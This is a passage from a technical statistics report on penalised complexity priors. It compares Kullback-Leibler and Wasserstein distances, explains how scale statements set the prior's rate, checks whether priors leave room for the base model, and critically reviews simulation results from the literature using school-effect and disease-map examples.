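They kept only the second part, because they wanted a measure of overdispersion that does not involve the mean, and then replaced the exact distance with √a. They could have reached the same result without choosing to drop the first part. As the factor's base distribution shrinks to a point, the first part stays finite, at about $ma/2$ for small $a$, while the second grows without limit, so the first vanishes when the analyst divides by the infinite constant. The distance depends on the mean only if the analyst ignores the hidden factor and compares the counts alone.

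*Flexible Bayesian Modeling of Counts* (2021) deals with another extension of the Poisson distribution, the gamma-count distribution, in which the waiting times between events follow a gamma distribution. Its distance calculation also compares two gamma distributions rather than the distributions of the counts.

The same choice exists for the schools, though it is easier to miss. The distance $d = \sigma$ comes from comparing the hidden deviations $\alpha_j$. Comparing the pupils' scores instead gives, for one school with $n$ pupils and a known overall average,

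$$d = \sqrt{r - \ln(1+r)}, \qquad r = \frac{n\sigma^2}{s^2}$$

This distance is finite and needs no rescaling, because the scores vary even when σ is zero. But it depends on the number of pupils and on how much their scores vary. With $s$ = 100 and σ = 20, the distance is 0.55 for a school with 25 pupils and 0.11 for a school with four. Close to the base model, the distance grows with σ² instead of σ.

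Comparing hidden effects gives a component the same prior in every model. Robert and Rousseau think that building a prior for one component regardless of the others "somewhat defies reason". The calculation for the schools gives them some support, because a σ of 20 points is equally far from the base in a district of tiny schools and in one of large schools, even though it would be barely detectable in the first district's data. But a prior based on the scores would change whenever a school admitted more pupils, and few people would want their beliefs about how much schools differ to depend on enrolment.

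### Wasserstein distance as an alternative

Bolin and colleagues propose to replace the KLD with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. Pair each draw $X$ from the first distribution with a draw $Y$ from the second, and choose the pairing that makes the average gap as small as possible. For an order $p$ of at least 1,

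$$W_p = \Big(\inf_{\text{pairings}} \mathrm{E}\,|X-Y|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

If the base is a single point at zero, every value of $X$ must be paired with zero, so the distance is $(\mathrm{E}|X|^p)^{1/p}$. For a school's deviation this equals σ if $p$ = 2 and about 0.80σ if $p$ = 1. Both are finite without any limiting argument, and the prior on σ is the same exponential distribution as before, with the constant 0.80 absorbed into the rate. Bolin and colleagues call the match a coincidence, but it lets us interpret σ in the PC prior as the typical number of points by which a school would have to move to reach the overall average, an interpretation that the rescaled KLD lacked. Their result also covers any other distribution that σ only rescales, as long as its $p$th moment is finite.

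For overdispersed counts with $p$ = 2, the Wasserstein distance from the hidden gamma factor to the constant 1 is exactly √a, which the KLD gives only approximately.

The Wasserstein distance is a true metric, the same in both directions, so using it avoids the dispute over direction. Simpson and colleagues describe the asymmetry of the KLD as "vital to the success of this method", but a symmetric distance leads to the same prior for a random effect, which weakens their claim. The prior favours simplicity with either kind of distance because distance is measured from the base model and the density decreases as distance increases.

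In exchange, the Wasserstein distance requires the analyst to choose its order $p$, and the data distribution must have enough finite moments. Bolin and colleagues had to use $p$ = 1 for the generalised Pareto distribution, a model for extreme events such as floods, because its variance is infinite when its tail is heavy. The distance is also hard to compute in general, although closed formulas exist for many common cases. It can also change when the analyst transforms $x$. At $a$ = 0.5, the Wasserstein distance of order 2 from the hidden factor to its base is 0.71, but 0.85 for the logarithm of the factor. The KLD between two distributions of the factor is the same on either scale.

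The Wasserstein distance has another drawback for the autoregressive process with base ρ = 1. The rescaled KLD gives a distance proportional to $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ for a series of any length, so ρ = 0.5 is always 71% as far from the base as ρ = 0. With the Wasserstein distance of order 2, the figure is 85% for a series of ten years and 99% for a series of a thousand. As the series gets longer, the Wasserstein distance hardly distinguishes one value of ρ from another. Bolin and colleagues defend the dependence on length as natural, because a constant series is equally simple at any length, while an autoregressive one becomes more complex with every year. But they concede that their method gives no meaningful prior for an infinitely long series.

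They also compared the two priors on simulated series of 10, 100 and 1,000 values, with a true ρ of 0.5 or −0.5 and 5,000 data sets for each setting. Both priors gave ρ a 90% probability of exceeding 0.9, which was badly wrong for these data. In the shortest series, both priors biased the estimates towards ρ = 1, the Wasserstein prior slightly less so. The bias disappeared in the longer series.

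## Turning the distance into a prior and setting its scale

Knowing how far a version of a component lies from the base model does not yet give it a probability. Any distribution over distances would, and Occam's razor rules out only those whose density fails to fall as the distance grows. Simpson and colleagues settle on one distribution by requiring the density to fall at a constant rate. For some number $r$ between 0 and 1, every distance $d$ and every further step δ,

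$$\frac{\pi(d+\delta)}{\pi(d)} = r^{\delta}$$

At the base model, where $d = 0$, this becomes $\pi(\delta) = \pi(0)\,r^{\delta}$, so the height of the density at the base determines it everywhere else. The total probability has to be one, and the area under $r^{\delta}$ from zero to infinity is $1/(-\ln r)$, so $\pi(0)$ must equal $-\ln r$. Writing λ for $-\ln r$ gives the exponential distribution:

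$$\pi(d) = \lambda e^{-\lambda d}$$

The penalty rate is λ, and the mean distance is 1/λ. When λ = 2, each further unit of distance cuts the density to 14% of its previous value.

The prior decays at a constant rate because few people have an intuition for the distance scale. A half-normal density stays nearly level at first and then drops ever faster, while a half-Cauchy density drops ever more slowly in its tail. An analyst who picks either has to decide at what distance the rate should change. In *Priors part 4*, Simpson argues that every decreasing distribution except the exponential has a point where its bulk turns into its tail, and that we can't necessarily reason about where that point should be.

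This is a sensible way to choose a default, but the result is a convention. Not knowing where the rate should change is not evidence that it is constant. A rate that is constant in $d$ is also not constant in the KLD, which is $d^2/2$. The argument is weakest where people understand the distance, as they do for a standard deviation in test points. Simpson and colleagues call the constant rate reasonable "without extra knowledge", and replace it with a heavier tail in regressions where only a few of many variables matter.

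### From the distance to the parameter

Software needs a prior for the flexibility parameter ξ itself. A small interval of ξ must have the same probability as the interval of distances that it covers. If ξ moves by a small amount, the distance moves by $|d'(\xi)|$ times that amount, where $d'$ is the derivative, so

$$\pi(\xi) = \lambda e^{-\lambda d(\xi)}\,|d'(\xi)|$$

The last factor raises the density wherever a small change in the parameter changes the model a lot. If the base model for an autocorrelation ρ is ρ = 1, the step from 0.94 to 0.99 covers four times as much distance as the step from 0.50 to 0.55. A uniform prior on ρ would give the two steps equal probability.

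Robert and Rousseau point out that the formula works only if each distance corresponds to a single parameter value. If the base model is ρ = 0, then ρ = 0.5 and ρ = −0.5 are equally far from it, and the formula doesn't determine how to divide the probability between them. Sørbye and Rue split it equally, which is an easy choice when there are only two symmetric values.

### The random effect

For the schools the distance is σ, its derivative is 1, and the prior is the exponential distribution $\pi(\sigma) = \lambda e^{-\lambda\sigma}$. Software that works with the precision τ = 1/σ² needs the same prior in another form. Since $\sigma = 1/\sqrt{\tau}$, the change of variables gives

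$$\pi(\tau) = \frac{\lambda}{2\tau\sqrt{\tau}}\;e^{-\lambda/\sqrt{\tau}}$$

which statisticians call a type-2 Gumbel distribution.

To fix λ, the user makes a scale statement: some interpretable quantity exceeds a limit $U$ with probability α. For σ the exponential distribution gives $\text{Prob}(\sigma > U) = e^{-\lambda U}$. Setting this equal to α yields

$$\lambda = -\frac{\ln\alpha}{U}$$

With $U$ = 1 and α = 0.01, λ is about 4.61 and the median of σ is ln 2/λ, or about 0.15. Averaged over the prior for σ, the variance of one school's deviation $\alpha_j$ is the mean of σ². For an exponential distribution this mean is 2/λ², so the standard deviation of $\alpha_j$ is √2/λ, or about 0.31.

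Both figures scale with $U$, so a user can choose $U$ by working backwards from the size of effect that seems plausible. In their study of larynx cancer, Simpson and colleagues set $U$ = 0.2/0.31 and α = 0.01 for the spline, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.2 for the effect on the log relative risk.

Gelman judged that σ could not realistically exceed about 100 points on the coaching test, which sets U at about 100 in P(σ > U) = α but leaves α to be chosen.

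| Scale statement | Rate λ (per point) | Median of σ | Standard deviation of one school's deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prob(σ > 100) = 0.01 | 0.046 | 15 | 31 |
| Prob(σ > 50) = 0.10 | 0.046 | 15 | 31 |
| Prob(σ > 100) = 0.05 | 0.030 | 23 | 47 |
| Prob(σ > 100) = 0.10 | 0.023 | 30 | 61 |

The top two rows describe the same prior. An exponential distribution has only one parameter, so anyone who gives σ a 1% chance of exceeding 100 points has also given it a 10% chance of exceeding 50 and a 50% chance of exceeding 15. Users may therefore want to check the median before accepting a statement about the tail. A user who mistook $U$ for the expected value of σ and kept α at 0.01 would get a prior whose median is 15% of $U$.

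Plotting the prior for the precision can mislead. With the statement in the top row, the Gumbel density peaks at the precision that corresponds to σ = 65 points, although the density of σ is highest at zero. Under both densities, σ has a 5% probability of exceeding 65 points. The peak moves because equal steps in precision correspond to very unequal steps in σ. Simpson and colleagues' requirement that the density be highest at the base model applies to the distance scale.

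### Student-t errors

For other components the distance takes more work. Simpson and colleagues originally computed the distance from Student-t errors to Gaussian ones numerically. *Priors part 4* gives an exact formula, which Simpson credits to Yongqiang Tang. For ν degrees of freedom, with the standard deviation held fixed,

$$d(\nu)^2 = 1 + \ln\frac{2\,\Gamma\!\left(\frac{\nu+1}{2}\right)^2}{(\nu-2)\,\Gamma\!\left(\frac{\nu}{2}\right)^2} - (\nu+1)\left[\psi\!\left(\tfrac{\nu+1}{2}\right)-\psi\!\left(\tfrac{\nu}{2}\right)\right]$$

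where Γ is the gamma function and ψ the digamma function. At ν = 10 this gives a distance of about 0.136.

The base is at ν = ∞, so the tail event is a small ν and the scale statement has the form Prob(ν < $U$) = α. The event ν < $U$ is the same as a distance greater than $d(U)$, which leads to λ = −ln(α)/$d(U)$. If ν is as likely to be below 10 as above it, λ is ln 2/0.136, or about 5.1. (The post's general formula for λ has the inverse of $d$ where it needs $d$, and its density for ν has a 4 in the denominator that should be a 2.)

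| Degrees of freedom ν | Distance from the Gaussian | Prior probability of a smaller ν |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.624 | 4% |
| 5 | 0.306 | 21% |
| 10 | 0.136 | 50% |
| 20 | 0.064 | 72% |
| 100 | 0.012 | 94% |

For a Student-t distribution, going from 10 degrees of freedom to 5 covers more distance than going from 10 to infinity. This matches the parameter's effect on the distribution's shape, since a Student-t with 20 degrees of freedom is already hard to tell from a Gaussian.

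Few analysts have an opinion about whether ν is below 10, so it matters how much the results depend on α. Simpson and colleagues kept $U$ at 10 and varied α from 0.2 to 0.8, which moves the prior probability of ν < 5 from 3% to 61%. They simulated 1,000 data sets for each combination of four true values of ν, from 5 to 100, and three sample sizes, from 100 to 10,000. Changing α barely affected the prior's performance. This suggests that α need not be chosen precisely, though ν was the only unknown in these simulations. They report similar results for more complex models.

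### Distances with an upper limit

An exponential distribution extends to infinity, but some distances can't. With ρ = 1 as the base for an autocorrelation, the distance is proportional to $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, which is largest at ρ = −1, where it equals √2. Sørbye and Rue therefore cut the exponential off at √2 and rescale what remains so that its total probability is one. The scale statement Prob(ρ > $U$) = α then requires

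$$\frac{1-e^{-\lambda\sqrt{1-U}}}{1-e^{-\lambda\sqrt{2}}} = \alpha$$

This equation has to be solved for λ numerically, and for some values of α it has no solution. As λ approaches zero, the density becomes flat over the possible distances, and the left side approaches $\sqrt{(1-U)/2}$. Sørbye and Rue therefore require α to be greater than this value. For $U$ = 0.9 the limit is about 0.224, so no PC prior with this base model can give ρ a 10% or 20% probability of exceeding 0.9.

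The restriction follows from Occam's razor, because a lower probability near ρ = 1 would need a density that rises with distance from the base model. An analyst who gives an autocorrelation above 0.9 only a 10% chance has probably chosen the wrong base model, so the failed calculation is a useful warning.

When the base model is ρ = 0, the distance has no upper limit, so any α between 0 and 1 is possible in Prob(|ρ| > $U$) = α. But Sørbye and Rue found such statements hard to use for processes that depend on several earlier values. For those processes, they recommend setting the scale through the variance of the one-step-ahead forecast error.

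A similar limit can apply to the model that Simpson and colleagues use for disease maps, now usually called BYM2. It splits the variation between regions into a smooth part, in which neighbours resemble each other, and an unstructured part. The mixing parameter φ is the smooth part's share of the variance, and the base model has φ = 0. If the distance at φ = 1 is finite, the prior can satisfy Prob(φ < $U$) = α only if α exceeds $d(U)/d(1)$.

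Truncating the prior sometimes makes little difference. *A Proper Random Walk Spline Model for Bayesian Smoothing* introduces a spline with a range parameter, roughly the distance along the curve at which the correlation has dropped to 0.1. An infinite range gives the ordinary spline, which serves as the base. Distance from the base can't exceed √3 (about 1.73), so the paper uses a truncated exponential prior. In its simulations, the range has a 10% prior probability of being less than half the length of the domain. With 100 points, a range of half the domain is only about 0.025 from the base, so about 90% of the prior probability lies within that distance and the density is almost zero well before the cut-off.

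### What the limit U refers to

A scale statement is clear only if the quantity in it has a clear meaning. In the schools example, σ is the standard deviation of the schools' deviations, and 100 points means the same in every district. For splines and maps, σ often has no fixed meaning.

A second-order random walk, a common kind of spline, describes a curve at evenly spaced points, and σ is the standard deviation of its bends, $x_t - 2x_{t-1} + x_{t-2}$. Small bends add up, so with σ = 0.01 the curve typically strays from a straight line by about 0.43 over 92 points, and by nearly three times as much over twice as many points. The PC prior for σ is exponential in both cases, but the same $U$ allows the curve to stray much further when there are more points.

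Simpson and colleagues warn about this and recommend first standardising the component, by rescaling it so that the geometric mean of its variances across points is one when σ = 1. Then σ is the typical size of the departure from the base model, however many points there are. *Scaling priors in two dimensions for Intrinsic Gaussian Markov Random Fields* (2021) finds that the scaling a component needs varies substantially with its dimension, order, size and structure. When the number of points changes, the exponential shape of a PC prior needs no adjustment, but $U$ does unless the component is already standardised. The paper's suggestion that PC priors would need no further scaling in this case therefore holds fully only for standardised components.

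The geometric mean fails for linear effects, as Ferrari and Ventrucci (2025) note in *A Standardization Procedure to Incorporate Variance Partitioning Based Priors*. The variance of a linear effect is zero wherever the measured variable is zero, and a single zero makes the geometric mean zero. Ferrari and Ventrucci instead divide each component by the square root of its average variance. The analyst has to choose a distribution for the measured variable to average over, and they suggest a uniform one as a default.

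### Scale statements in recent studies

Three recent studies show how analysts choose $U$. *Modelling the Spatially Varying Non-Linear Effects of Heat Exposure* (Chen, Blangiardo and colleagues, 2025) models summer deaths among people over 65 in 2,145 Swiss municipalities. *Joint Bayesian models for validating spatial health-event databases against a gold standard* (2026) compares maps of the same health events from different sources. *Comparing statistical learning models in wastewater-based epidemiology* (2026) maps norovirus in sewage.

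| Study | Component | Scale statement | Median of σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | year, region and temperature effects | Prob(σ > 1) = 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Chen and colleagues | day of the year | Prob(σ > 0.01) = 0.01 | 0.0015 |
| *Joint Bayesian models* | regional effects | Prob(σ > 1) = 0.01 | 0.15 |
| *Comparing statistical learning models* | place and time effects | Prob(σ > 10) = 0.05 | 2.3 |
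| *A Proper Random Walk Spline Model* | simulated curves | Prob(σ > 0.5) = 0.01 | 0.08 |

Chen and colleagues' model predicts the logarithm of the death rate, and they justify the limit of 1 by associating σ = 1 with risks more than exp(2) (about seven) times higher. They made the limit for the day of the year a hundred times smaller to keep the seasonal curve smooth and leave seasonal changes to the temperature effect. They also planned a check with a limit of 1.

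As written, though, the seasonal component is a second-order random walk over the 92 days of summer, and σ is the standard deviation of its daily changes in slope. At σ = 0.01, the curve could stray from a straight line by about 0.43 on the log scale, which changes the death rate by roughly 50%. If the software standardised the component first, the same σ would allow a change of only about 1%. Readers can't tell how strict the prior is without knowing which version the software fitted. Chen and colleagues make a similar complaint about an earlier study of Barcelona, saying its prior settings are hard to interpret elsewhere because the spatial prior was unscaled.

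The norovirus study also set a scale for its spatial range, the distance over which levels in different places are related. It gives ranges below 5 kilometres a 5% probability. It supports this choice with a plot of how differences between measurements grow with distance, which suggested a range of about 20 kilometres. An analyst who makes such a plot from the data that the model will analyse uses the same evidence twice. The harm is probably small here, because the 5-kilometre limit is well below the 20-kilometre estimate.

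Chen and colleagues and *Joint Bayesian models* both set Prob(φ < 0.5) = 0.5 for the mixing parameter φ, to avoid favouring either the smooth or the unstructured part. This makes the median neutral, but on the distance scale the density is still highest at φ = 0, where there is no smooth part.

*Joint Bayesian models* includes one model in which the discrepancy between data sources has no spatial structure. For the precision of this effect, it keeps the R-INLA default, a gamma prior with shape 1 and rate 0.00005, and calls it weakly informative. That prior gives σ a 0.5% probability of exceeding 0.1, whereas the PC prior for the spatial effects in the other models gives 63%. Stating both priors as probabilities about σ makes this difference easy to see, which their parameters alone do not.

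The scales of different components also interact. Ripstein and colleagues gave the overdispersion in their death counts a flatter prior than the spatial effect, so that the model would attribute unexplained variation to independent noise before adding spatial structure. This preference depends on both penalty rates, so it can't be seen from the scale statement for either component alone.

Some analysts skip the statement. Brachem and Kneib (2026), in *Reconciling Interpretability with Covariate-Dependent Shape Flexibility in Penalized Transformation Models*, let the shape of a distribution depart from a Gaussian base. They gave the variance that controls this departure a Weibull prior with shape ½ and scale 0.05, guided by earlier empirical work. This is the same as an exponential prior on the standard deviation with a rate of 1/√0.05, or about 4.47. The probability that the standard deviation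 exceeds 1 is then 1.1%, which nearly matches the common statement $U$ = 1, α = 0.01.

Brachem and Kneib then simulated 5,000 distributions from the prior and measured the total variation distance of each from the Gaussian. The median distance was 0.069, and 5% of the distances exceeded 0.258. They present this as a check, not a formal calibration, and say that the prior would be easier to interpret if its scale came from a statement about such distances. Simulation is a good habit even for users who start from a scale statement, because it shows what a limit on σ implies for the data.

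Robert and Rousseau note that PC priors leave many quantities for the user to specify and calibrate, although they add that Bayesians may consider this a good thing. Simpson answers in *Priors part 4* that only the analyst can know what information to include. Yet the statement $U$ = 1, α = 0.01 has begun to look like a default. This is defensible for effects on the log of a rate, since σ = 1 means much the same in one study of death rates as in another. Copying it to a model of test scores would give a prior median of 0.15 points for the difference between schools, repeating the mistake that scale statements were meant to prevent.

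### A disputed resemblance to the Jeffreys prior

Simpson and colleagues also claim a link between PC priors and the Jeffreys prior, whose density is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information $I(\xi)$. Close to a base model that is an ordinary member of its family, they describe the PC prior as a "tilted Jeffreys' prior". With a factor λ that their printed formula omits, the approximation is

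$$\pi(\xi) \approx \lambda\sqrt{I(\xi)}\;e^{-\lambda m(\xi)}, \qquad m(\xi) = \int_0^{\xi}\sqrt{I(s)}\,ds$$

The square root in front is the Jeffreys prior, and the exponential tilts it towards the base.

Robert and Rousseau reply that a simpler formula follows directly from the approximation of the KLD by $\tfrac12 I(0)\,\xi^2$:

$$\pi(\xi) \approx \lambda\sqrt{I(0)}\;e^{-\lambda\sqrt{I(0)}\,\xi}$$

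This is an exponential distribution with rate $\lambda\sqrt{I(0)}$. They doubt that the more elaborate version is more accurate and conclude that the PC prior shares "no common feature" with Jeffreys priors, either near the base or far from it.

The autocorrelation example, with base ρ = 0, supports their doubt about accuracy. For two years of data, the exact distance at ρ = 0.5 is 0.536. Robert and Rousseau's approximation gives 0.500 and that of Simpson and colleagues gives 0.573, so one is too low and the other too high by about the same amount. A Jeffreys prior is characterised by how $I(\xi)$ changes with the parameter, but the approximation of the KLD that both sides start from contains only the value of $I(\xi)$ at the base.

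Both priors are invariant to reparameterisation, however, and they can look alike well away from the base, so "no common feature" goes too far. Sørbye and Rue observe that their prior for ρ with base 0 is quite similar to the reference prior when the penalty rate is small. At a rate of 1, it gives |ρ| a 58% probability of exceeding 0.5 and a 28% probability of exceeding 0.9, compared with 67% and 29% under the reference prior.

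For a random effect, the PC prior no longer resembles the Jeffreys prior. The Jeffreys prior for the standard deviation σ of the hidden school deviations is proportional to 1/σ, which is equivalent to the flat prior on log σ that fails in the school model. Its density is infinite at σ = 0, while the PC prior's density there is λ, which is finite but high enough to favour identical schools.

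## Checking that the prior leaves room for the base model

Analysts who have copied a prior or accepted a software default can also use the distance scale to check it. Reversing the change of variables converts any candidate prior for ξ into a density for $d$, which they can plot to see its height at $d = 0$, the base model.

Simpson and colleagues define overfitting informally in terms of this plot. A prior overfits if its density is zero at the base model, and avoids overfitting if its density is highest there and falls as the distance grows. They argue that the posterior can only settle on a true base model if the prior puts enough probability close to it, and that a falling density means stronger evidence is needed to reach a flexible model than to stay at the base.

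*Placating Pugilistic Pachyderms*, a set of lecture slides by Simpson, Rue and colleagues, considers a random effect on the logarithm of a count. It limits σ to 7.2, which keeps the expected counts below 2,147,483,648, about the largest integer that computers conveniently store. A uniform prior on σ from 0 to 7.2 has a positive density at the base model, so it doesn't overfit in this sense, but its density stays constant over that range instead of decreasing away from the base model.

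It matters which scale the analyst plots. Suppose someone gives the variance σ² of the school effect an exponential distribution with rate $k$. Plotted against σ², the density is highest at zero and looks like a model case of Occam's razor. But the distance for a random effect is σ, and on that scale the density is

$$\pi(\sigma) = 2k\sigma\,e^{-k\sigma^2}$$

which is zero at σ = 0. Plotting against the precision is no use either, because there the density of any ordinary prior, including the PC prior, dwindles to nothing as the precision goes to infinity.

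Whether a prior passes this check can depend on the choice of distance. If the analyst compares the pupils' scores instead of the hidden school deviations, the distance near the base grows with σ², so the exponential prior on the variance passes. A gamma prior on the precision fails with both distances, which makes its failure more serious.

### A finite mean excludes the base model

Often the analyst doesn't need the plot. Simpson and colleagues prove that any continuous prior on the precision τ with a finite mean overfits. The argument takes a few lines. Suppose that the density of σ stays above some positive number $c$ for all σ between 0 and δ. Since τ = 1/σ²,

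$$\mathrm{E}(\tau) = \int_0^\infty \frac{\pi(\sigma)}{\sigma^2}\,d\sigma \;\ge\; c\int_0^{\delta}\frac{d\sigma}{\sigma^2} = \infty$$

So if the prior mean of the precision is finite, the density of σ cannot stay above any positive number near the base model, and if it has a limit at σ = 0, that limit is zero. Every gamma distribution has a finite mean, so every gamma prior on a precision fails this check, however vague it is. These include R-INLA's default and the gamma priors with two tiny, equal parameters that the WinBUGS manuals made popular.

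A similar theorem holds for Student-t errors. For large ν, the distance from the Gaussian is about 1.22/ν, so a prior on the degrees of freedom ν with a finite mean has zero density at the Gaussian. *A Proper Random Walk Spline Model for Bayesian Smoothing* gives the most recent such result, for a model that becomes the ordinary spline when its range parameter ϱ is infinite. The distance shrinks like $\varrho^{-3/2}$, so a prior under which $\varrho^{3/2}$ has a finite mean has zero density at the ordinary spline. A gamma or log-normal prior on the range, either of which an analyst might pick without much thought, therefore has zero density there.

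All three theorems follow from one fact: if $1/d$ has a finite mean, the density at the base model is zero.

| Component | Far from zero, 1/d grows like | The base is excluded if this is finite |
|---|---|---|
| Random effect | √τ | mean of √τ |
| Student-t errors | ν | mean of ν |
| Random-walk spline with a range | ϱ^(3/2) | mean of ϱ^(3/2) |

For the random effect, this result is stronger than the published one because √τ can have a finite mean when τ does not. For example, the exponential prior on the variance has an infinite mean precision, so the published theorem does not apply to it, but the mean of √τ is finite, which is enough to show the problem.

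The 2026 theorem also adds a condition missing from the 2014 proofs: the density of the prior must eventually stop rising. Without it, a density with ever narrower spikes could have a finite mean and still not converge to zero at the base. Nobody uses such priors, so this gap in the proofs doesn't affect the advice.

### How much probability is missing

Simpson and colleagues compare a gamma prior on the precision τ, with shape 1 and rate 0.0076, with the PC prior that has $U$ = 0.968 and α = 0.01. Under the gamma prior, the probability that σ is below 0.01 is $e^{-76}$, because τ would have to exceed 10,000.

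| Event | Gamma prior | PC prior |
|---|---|---|
| σ below 0.01 | about 10⁻³³ | 4.6% |
| σ below 0.05 | 4.8% | 21% |
| σ below 0.1 | 47% | 38% |
| σ above 0.5 | 3.0% | 9.3% |
| σ above 1 | 0.8% | 0.9% |

The gamma prior leaves no room near the base model, σ = 0, even though its typical values make it look stricter than the PC prior. Its median for σ is 0.10, against 0.15 for the PC prior, and it gives values above 0.5 only a third as much probability. But its density is zero at σ = 0, and because the likelihood is finite there, the posterior density is zero too, whatever the data.

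Whether this does harm depends on how precise the data are. Suppose eight groups have no real differences, their overall mean is known, and the group averages scatter exactly as much as chance predicts. Every group's estimate should then be pulled all the way to the overall mean. Averaging the pull over the posterior for σ gives the following results.

| Standard error of each group's average | Pull under the gamma prior | Pull under the PC prior |
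|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 16% | 74% |
| 1 | 97% | 94% |

In the first row, the gamma prior makes eight identical groups look different, as its critics say it does. The standard error of 0.02 is realistic, since a district with about 2,500 deaths gives roughly that for the logarithm of its death rate. In the second row, the data are too noisy to distinguish a σ of 0.07, where the gamma density peaks, from zero. The forbidden region is then too small to matter, and the "overfitting" prior shrinks the estimates slightly more than the PC prior does.

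A prior that overfits according to the definition can still underfit in practice. R-INLA's default gamma prior does so when test scores are measured in points, because it is so tight that the schools' estimates would be nearly identical whatever their pupils scored. The definition depends only on the density at zero, so the analyst also has to check where the rest of the probability lies.

The definition also treats mild and severe failures alike. If the exponential prior on the variance has the same median as the PC prior above, it gives σ a 0.3% probability of being below 0.01. That is lower than the PC prior's 4.6% but far higher than $10^{-33}$, and a moderate amount of data can overcome it. The slides allow for this by adding a more mathematical condition, that the density of an overfitting prior should go to zero rapidly near the base model.

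If the base model is true, enough data will usually make the posterior concentrate there even when the prior density at the base is zero, as long as every interval around the base has positive prior probability. *A Proper Random Walk Spline Model for Bayesian Smoothing* therefore goes too far when it concludes that zero density prevents this. Concentration does take far more data than it would with a positive, finite density at the base. For that case, Simpson and colleagues cite a theorem by Bochkina and Green under which the posterior behaves in large samples like the maximum likelihood estimate, even though the base lies on the edge of the parameter space.

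Statisticians who test hypotheses sometimes want a prior that fails this check. If the density is positive at the base model and the base model is true, evidence for it grows only like the square root of the sample size, whereas evidence against a false base model grows much faster. Johnson and Rossell therefore proposed priors with almost no density near the null hypothesis, which makes the two rates more even. Simpson and colleagues accept this, but think that priors suited to testing generally give poor predictions, and vice versa. The check is therefore meant for priors used in prediction, and zero density at the base model isn't always a mistake.

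### Degrees of freedom in a simulation

The most direct test of the definition is the Student-t simulation, which this report has so far used only to show that α hardly matters. The true ν was 5, 10, 20 or 100, and the samples had 100, 1,000 or 10,000 observations. Simpson and colleagues analysed each data set with seven PC priors and with four exponential priors on ν, with means of 5, 10, 20 and 100. For every setting, they averaged the posteriors from its 1,000 data sets and recorded the median and central 95% interval of the averaged posterior.

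On the distance scale, the exponential priors with means of 5, 10 and 20 peak at the distances corresponding to ν = 7, 17 and 37, and they give the Gaussian zero density. Uniform priors are another common choice. Raising their upper limit makes them more committed, even if the aim is to make them less so. The probability that ν is below 10 is 44% with a range of 2 to 20, but only 8% with a range of 2 to 100. Both priors exclude the Gaussian and every model between it and the upper limit.

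With nearly Gaussian data (ν = 100) and 100 observations, the PC priors gave wide intervals, which moved towards high values of ν as the sample grew. Under the exponential priors, the results depended heavily on the prior mean, even with 10,000 observations. With 100 observations, the exponential priors gave practically the same posterior whether the true ν was 5 or 100. They did well only when ν was low and the sample was large enough for the data to outweigh the prior.

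The priors differed more sharply in coverage. A 95% interval should contain the true value in about 95% of data sets. With the PC priors, coverage was never below 90% and tended to be somewhat too high. With the exponential priors, it was sometimes reasonable and sometimes far too low, and in several settings it was zero.

Part of this result has little to do with the density at the base model. An exponential prior with mean 5 gives ν a probability of less than one in 100 trillion of exceeding 100, so it is unsurprising that its interval misses a true value of 100. A PC prior with $U$ = 10 and α = 0.5 gives the same event a probability of 6%. The two priors differ both in their density at the base model and in how they distribute probability elsewhere, and the simulation doesn't separate these effects. The exponential prior with mean 100 is a fairer comparison near the Gaussian, since it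 gives ν a 37% probability of exceeding 100, but it gives values below 10 a probability of only 8%.

Even 10,000 observations do not settle the matter, because one observation from a Student-t distribution with ν = 100 carries on average only about 0.000076 nits of evidence against the Gaussian. Ten thousand of them add up to less than one nit, so any prior will strongly influence the result. The error also matters little in practice. A Student-t with 20 degrees of freedom gives every event a probability within about three percentage points of the Gaussian's, so an analyst who reports 20 when the truth is 100 has estimated ν badly but will predict almost as well. Simpson and colleagues say they care about prediction, but this simulation measures how well ν is estimated.

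They conclude that priors with zero density at the Gaussian "will invariably lead to bad learning models". "Invariably" is too strong, because the exponential priors performed well at low ν and large samples. They also did not simulate exactly Gaussian data, where their argument applies most directly. Still, an analyst choosing between these two families has good reason to use the PC prior, since its worst result was a slightly narrow interval.

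### Does the tail matter?

A prior can pass at zero and still go wrong further out. Simpson and colleagues examined this in the simplest hierarchical model there is, with seven unknown means $x_i$, one noisy observation of each, and a random-effect prior:

$$y_i \sim N(x_i,\,1), \qquad x_i \sim N(0,\,\sigma^2), \qquad i = 1,\dots,7$$

The estimate of each mean is its observation pulled towards zero by a fraction equal to the posterior average of κ = 1/(1 + σ²), the same pull as in the school example with a standard error of 1. The risk is the average total squared error over repeated data for fixed true means. Using the raw observations as estimates gives a risk of exactly 7 whatever the true means are, so 7 is the benchmark.

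Their comparison prior was the half-Cauchy on σ. Polson and Scott (2011) had argued in *On the half-Cauchy prior for a global scale parameter* that it should replace the inverse-gamma as the default, because it performs very well when the true means are near zero and loses little performance elsewhere. The priors differ a good deal in how much shrinkage they imply before any data are seen.

| Prior on σ | Pull above 90% | Pull from 10% to 90% | Pull below 10% |
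|---|---|---|---|
| PC prior, $U$ = 1 | 78% | 22% | about 0.0001% |
| PC prior, $U$ = 5 | 26% | 67% | 6% |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 1 | 20% | 59% | 20% |

The PC priors have α = 0.01. Despite these differences, the PC prior with $U$ = 5 and the half-Cauchy had almost the same risk, differing slightly only when the true means were very large. The PC prior with $U$ = 1 did worse. Its risk rose above 7 once the true means were large, so the analyst would have done better to use the raw data.

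For example, suppose all seven true means are 3.8 and the noise is typical. The likelihood alone would imply a pull toward zero of about 7%. With $U$ = 5, the most probable σ implies 9%, which is harmless. With $U$ = 1, it implies 18%, and each estimate comes out about 0.7 too low. This pull is what the prior specifies, because $U$ = 1 means that effects are unlikely to exceed 0.93. If that is right, a strong pull helps. When the squared means add up to less than 1, even guessing zero every time has a risk below 1.

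With 25 pupils per school, the standard error is 20 points, so $U$ = 5 corresponds to a limit of 100 points for σ and $U$ = 1 to a limit of 20. The 100-point limit for the coaching test is therefore about as safe as the half-Cauchy, but a user who wrongly set the limit at 20 points could do worse than with no pooling.

Simpson and colleagues infer that the heavy tail of the half-Cauchy matters less than a finite density at the base model. The study supports the claim about the tail well, for seven means and a sensible $U$, and only the scale made a visible difference. But it can't show that a finite density matters, because every prior it compares has a positive, finite density at σ = 0. A gamma prior on the precision, which gives zero density there, would have been the natural fourth candidate.

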